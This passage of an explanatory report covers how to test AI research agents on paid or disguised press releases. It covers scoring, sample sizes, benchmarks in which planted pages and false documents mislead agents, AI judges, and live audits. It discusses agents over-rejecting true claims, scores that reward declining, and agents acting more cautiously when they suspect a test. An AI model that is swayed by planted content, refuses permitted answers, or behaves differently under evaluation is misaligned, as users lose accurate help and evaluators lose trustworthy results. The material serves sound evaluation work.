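| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0.45 |
| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 0.45 |
| Never decides | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0.25 |
| Checks the record | 10% | 75% | 65 points | 0.14 |

The agent that rejects everything and the agent that believes everything both have a gap of zero, because neither one's answers depend on whether the claim is true. The agent that rejects everything still looks safer than the one that checks the record if we count only false endorsements.

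The gap weights both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often more serious than the other. With the 20-to-1 ratio of harm to benefit from the earlier insulin example, a better score would be the true acceptance rate minus 20 times the false endorsement rate. The agent that checks the record would score 0.75 − 2.0 = −1.25, and the agent that rejects everything would score 0, so rejecting everything would be the better of the two policies for a question about insulin doses. A tester should therefore publish both rates and not just the gap.

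The Brier score is most useful for the companies without a laboratory record. Suppose 39% of their claims are true, which is the probability from the earlier example of a release with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An agent that answered 39% every time would score 0.24. One that believed the sellers and answered 80% would score 0.41, and one that dismissed every claim and answered 5% would score 0.35. For 39% to be a fair target, the tester would have to give the agent some basis for it, such as a record of how the issuers' earlier claims turned out. A good score would show that the agent can use such a record, but not that its probabilities are right for real releases.

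### How many cases a test needs

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a perfect result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 endorsed nothing in the 44 cases that Chen and colleagues ran for each kind of manipulation, but its true endorsement rate for any one kind could still be as high as 6.6% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). With no endorsements in 100 cases, the limit would be 3.0%, and lowering it to 1% would take 299 cases.

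Claude's 264 cases across all six kinds of manipulation use the same 44 questions, and an agent that resists one manipulation of a question is more likely to resist another. The limit would fall to 1.1% only if the cases were independent. If the outcomes for one question had a correlation of *r*, its six cases would count as about 6 / (1 + 5r) independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, the 264 cases would count as about 75, and the limit would be 3.9%. The real correlation is unknown, because it can't be estimated from an agent that never failed. The Pellimar test has the same problem, since its 1,600 answers would come from 32 versions of each of only 50 independent companies.

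Comparing two conditions takes more cases. Suppose the label reduces endorsement from 40% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, the tester would need about 350 companies with the label and 350 without it. If the agent instead saw every company both with and without the label, about 155 companies would be enough, assuming the label turned an endorsement into a non-endorsement for 15% of them and did the opposite for 5%. Testing whether the label reduces belief in false claims more than in true ones would take even more cases, because the tester would be comparing two differences.

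### What existing benchmarks cover

*Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, concludes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the cited passage and to the reliability of the source. Several benchmarks check one or two of these links.

*RAGCap-Bench* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 255 multiple-choice questions to test several skills, including recognising poor sources. For some questions, a model has to select every less credible page from a list and no others. When the prompt included examples of poor sources, models got between 10% and 40% of these questions completely right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers added later, both scored 35%, and the small open model Qwen3-32B scored 40%. The spacing of the scores implies that there were only about 20 such questions, so this difference amounts to one question.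 The prompt lists company websites that are mainly promotional as an example of low-quality sources. The test may therefore show whether a model can recognise promotion, but not whether it can tell a true promotional claim from a false one.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing paid news. It adds one unreliable page to real search results in each of 300 cases, 60 of them about advertising. Across all five kinds of risk, the planted page misled GPT-4.1-mini 90.5% of the time when the software passed it the results of a single search. The rate was 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could run its own searches. In the advertising cases, the harm was recommending a specific product to users "regardless of actual quality", so an agent gets no credit for recommending a good product that it found through an advertisement. Dong and colleagues kept a case only if the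 planted page had misled an agent based on Qwen3-8B, which partly explains the high rates. Only 60 of their 192 draft advertising cases passed this filter and the other checks.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied the source more systematically. They wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks, and gave them to two open-source research agents running three models. Without the documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With three documents in the style of a research paper, 61% of reports adopted it, compared with 44% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Attributing the papers to less authoritative institutions reduced the rate from 61% to 46%. This is good evidence that presentation matters, but every document was false, so an agent that distrusted everything would have scored perfectly.

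The way the researchers established falsehood has a less obvious problem. They counted a claim as false if reliable sources contradicted it, or if their checks established that the thing it described didn't exist. That may work for an invented economic statistic, but it would work badly for a small company's new product, which can be real before anyone else has written about it.

*DRNOISE* measures how often one false document overturns an answer that the agent could already get right:

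conditional deference = tasks solved without the document but answered with its false value / tasks solved without it

The average was 80% for GPT-5.4 and 73% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one set of runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it, although the records that refuted it were still available. The researchers also changed the kind of source. GPT-5.4 adopted the false value in 84% of the tasks when it came from a trade-publication review, 83% for an official audit report and 54% for an anonymous forum post. But the forum post also hedged its claim, so the lower figure may reflect the wording as well as the source.

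Rousseau and colleagues' simulator comes closest to testing a site's apparent trustworthiness separately from a document's accuracy. It can produce accurate documents on disreputable sites or false documents on respectable-looking ones. They tested 12 systems on 400 questions, changing one property at a time, but never combined a disreputable site with a false document, so their results can't show whether distrusting a site helps an agent more with false claims than it hurts with true ones.

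Their main score would also reward false rejection. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and the following for declining to answer:

1 − (share of trustworthy documents × share of relevant documents × share of factual documents)

If every site looks disreputable, the first share is zero and an agent gets full marks for declining, even when every document is accurate. Rousseau and colleagues argue that nobody should require an agent to rely on a source that looks unreliable. Their position is reasonable for the fake-news domains they used, but less so for a small company's press release about its own prices.

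Other benchmarks grade the sources in finished reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) puts companies' investor-relations sites in the same high-trust group as Reuters. That grouping suits revenue figures much better than claims about how well a product works. *ICBCBench* (2026) multiplies a source's authority by its recency, so a new release on a leading financial outlet's site could score close to the maximum. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests 14 models on whether their links work, lead to relevant pages and support accurate statements. An answer that quoted HealthyCareMaster's 84.7% correctly would probably pass these checks. *Super Research* (2026) flags reports in which one reference supplies too many of the citations, but ten copies of a release at ten addresses could look like a variety of sources.

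One of the eight scores that Jin and colleagues use rewards pages that are open about their ownership and funding. A clearly labelled release could score well and a disguised one badly, which is a sensible incentive. However, the score rates the page and doesn't measure what the agent concluded from it.

| Benchmark | Date | Size | Does it test true claims from suspect sources? | Does it vary payment alone? |
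|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch, by Dong and colleagues | September 2025 | 300 cases, 60 on advertising | No | No |
| RAGCap-Bench, by Lin and colleagues | October 2025, later updated | 255 questions, about 20 on credibility | No | No |
| SourceBench, by Jin and colleagues | February 2026 | 100 questions, 3,996 sources | No | No |
| MisKnow-Agent, by Zhu and colleagues | July 2026 | 100 tasks, 5,933 false documents | No | No |
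| *DRNOISE* | July 2026 | 100 tasks, with and without a false document | No | No |
| DeepStress, by Rousseau and colleagues | July 2026 | 400 questions | Yes | No |

### Judges, suspicious agents and artificial searches

A test with thousands of answers needs an AI judge, which may share the agent's weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to write the false documents, judge the reports and run some of the agents. The judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 99.7% of 300 reports. That is reassuring for this narrow task, in which the judge was told exactly which false conclusion to look for, but it doesn't show that the same model could judge whether an answer deserved trust. Dong and colleagues had a judge rate how useful answers seemed. Agents running their own searches averaged 91.4 out of 100 without the planted page and 92.2 with it.

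The judge in the Pellimar test should be given the claim and the answer but not the label or the host, in case it is also biased toward newspapers. People should check a sample of its verdicts on both true and false claims, especially for answers such as "Pellimar says its band is accurate", which one judge might call an endorsement and another an attribution.

To judge citations, *CompareDR* (2026) asks for separate verdicts on whether the cited source supports the statement and whether the evidence as a whole does. A statement that HealthyCareMaster's ring is 84.7% accurate could pass the first check and fail the second. Under its instructions, failing to obtain a source also doesn't count as contradicting a claim, which would help protect true claims about little-known products.

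An agent may behave more cautiously if it recognises a test. Thirty questions in a row about unknown wristbands would strongly suggest one, so the tester should mix them with ordinary questions and run each question in a new session. The agent's written reasoning may mention a suspicion, but the agent could also suspect a test without writing so. A better check is to include some real products from small companies and see whether the agent treats them differently from similar invented ones.

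The timing of artificial search results can also distort the scores. Zhu and colleagues found that reports adopted a false conclusion 40.5% of the time when the false documents were available before the research began, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. The documents' rank in the results made almost no difference. The tester should let the agent find the release through its own searches, as it would on the web.

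The model that writes the test cases also affects the failure rate. When Dong and colleagues used Qwen3-8B instead of o4-mini to write them, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate fell from 90.5% to 76.4%. So an agent that fails 30% of the time on one benchmark isn't necessarily safer than one that fails 50% of the time on another.

If the tester puts the label in a banner and the agent's reading tool strips out banners, the model will receive the same text with or without the label. The developer might then conclude that the model ignores labels when it never received one. Storing the exact text the model received would let the developer tell whether the tool removed the label or the model ignored it, which matters because the two faults need different repairs.

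### Checking the results on the live web

A laboratory test can show how a label changes an answer, but not how often agents encounter paid releases. To measure that, testers have to ask real agents real questions, as NewsGuard and NPR did with disguised election sites. Dong and colleagues also found that an AI classifier flagged 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked search results as probable content farms. Separately, they found that giving Qwen3-8B access to search reversed its yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, mostly towards accepting risky or unproven treatments, though some of these reversals may have been ordinary variation between runs.

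An audit of paid news could use the same few hundred small-company products suggested earlier for counting citations. The auditor would decide in advance which claims to check and what would count as proof, using regulators' registers, court records or the auditor's own purchase of the product. The sample needs plenty of genuine products so that the audit can detect when agents wrongly reject them. The auditor should ask each agent every question several times on different days, and record the model's version and every page it cited.

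Such an audit can't establish why an agent believed a release. Companies that hide their labels may also make worse products or write more persuasively, so comparing labelled and unlabelled releases would mix the effect of the label with the effects of product quality and persuasive writing.

An auditor could connect the two methods by replaying the searches. The auditor would store the real pages an agent received, remove or restore a label in the stored copy, and ask the question again. The rest would stay unchanged, including untidy layouts and irrelevant results that an invented collection might lack. If the label changed the answers in the Pellimar test but not in the replay, the developer would have good reason to doubt that the test result applied to real pages.
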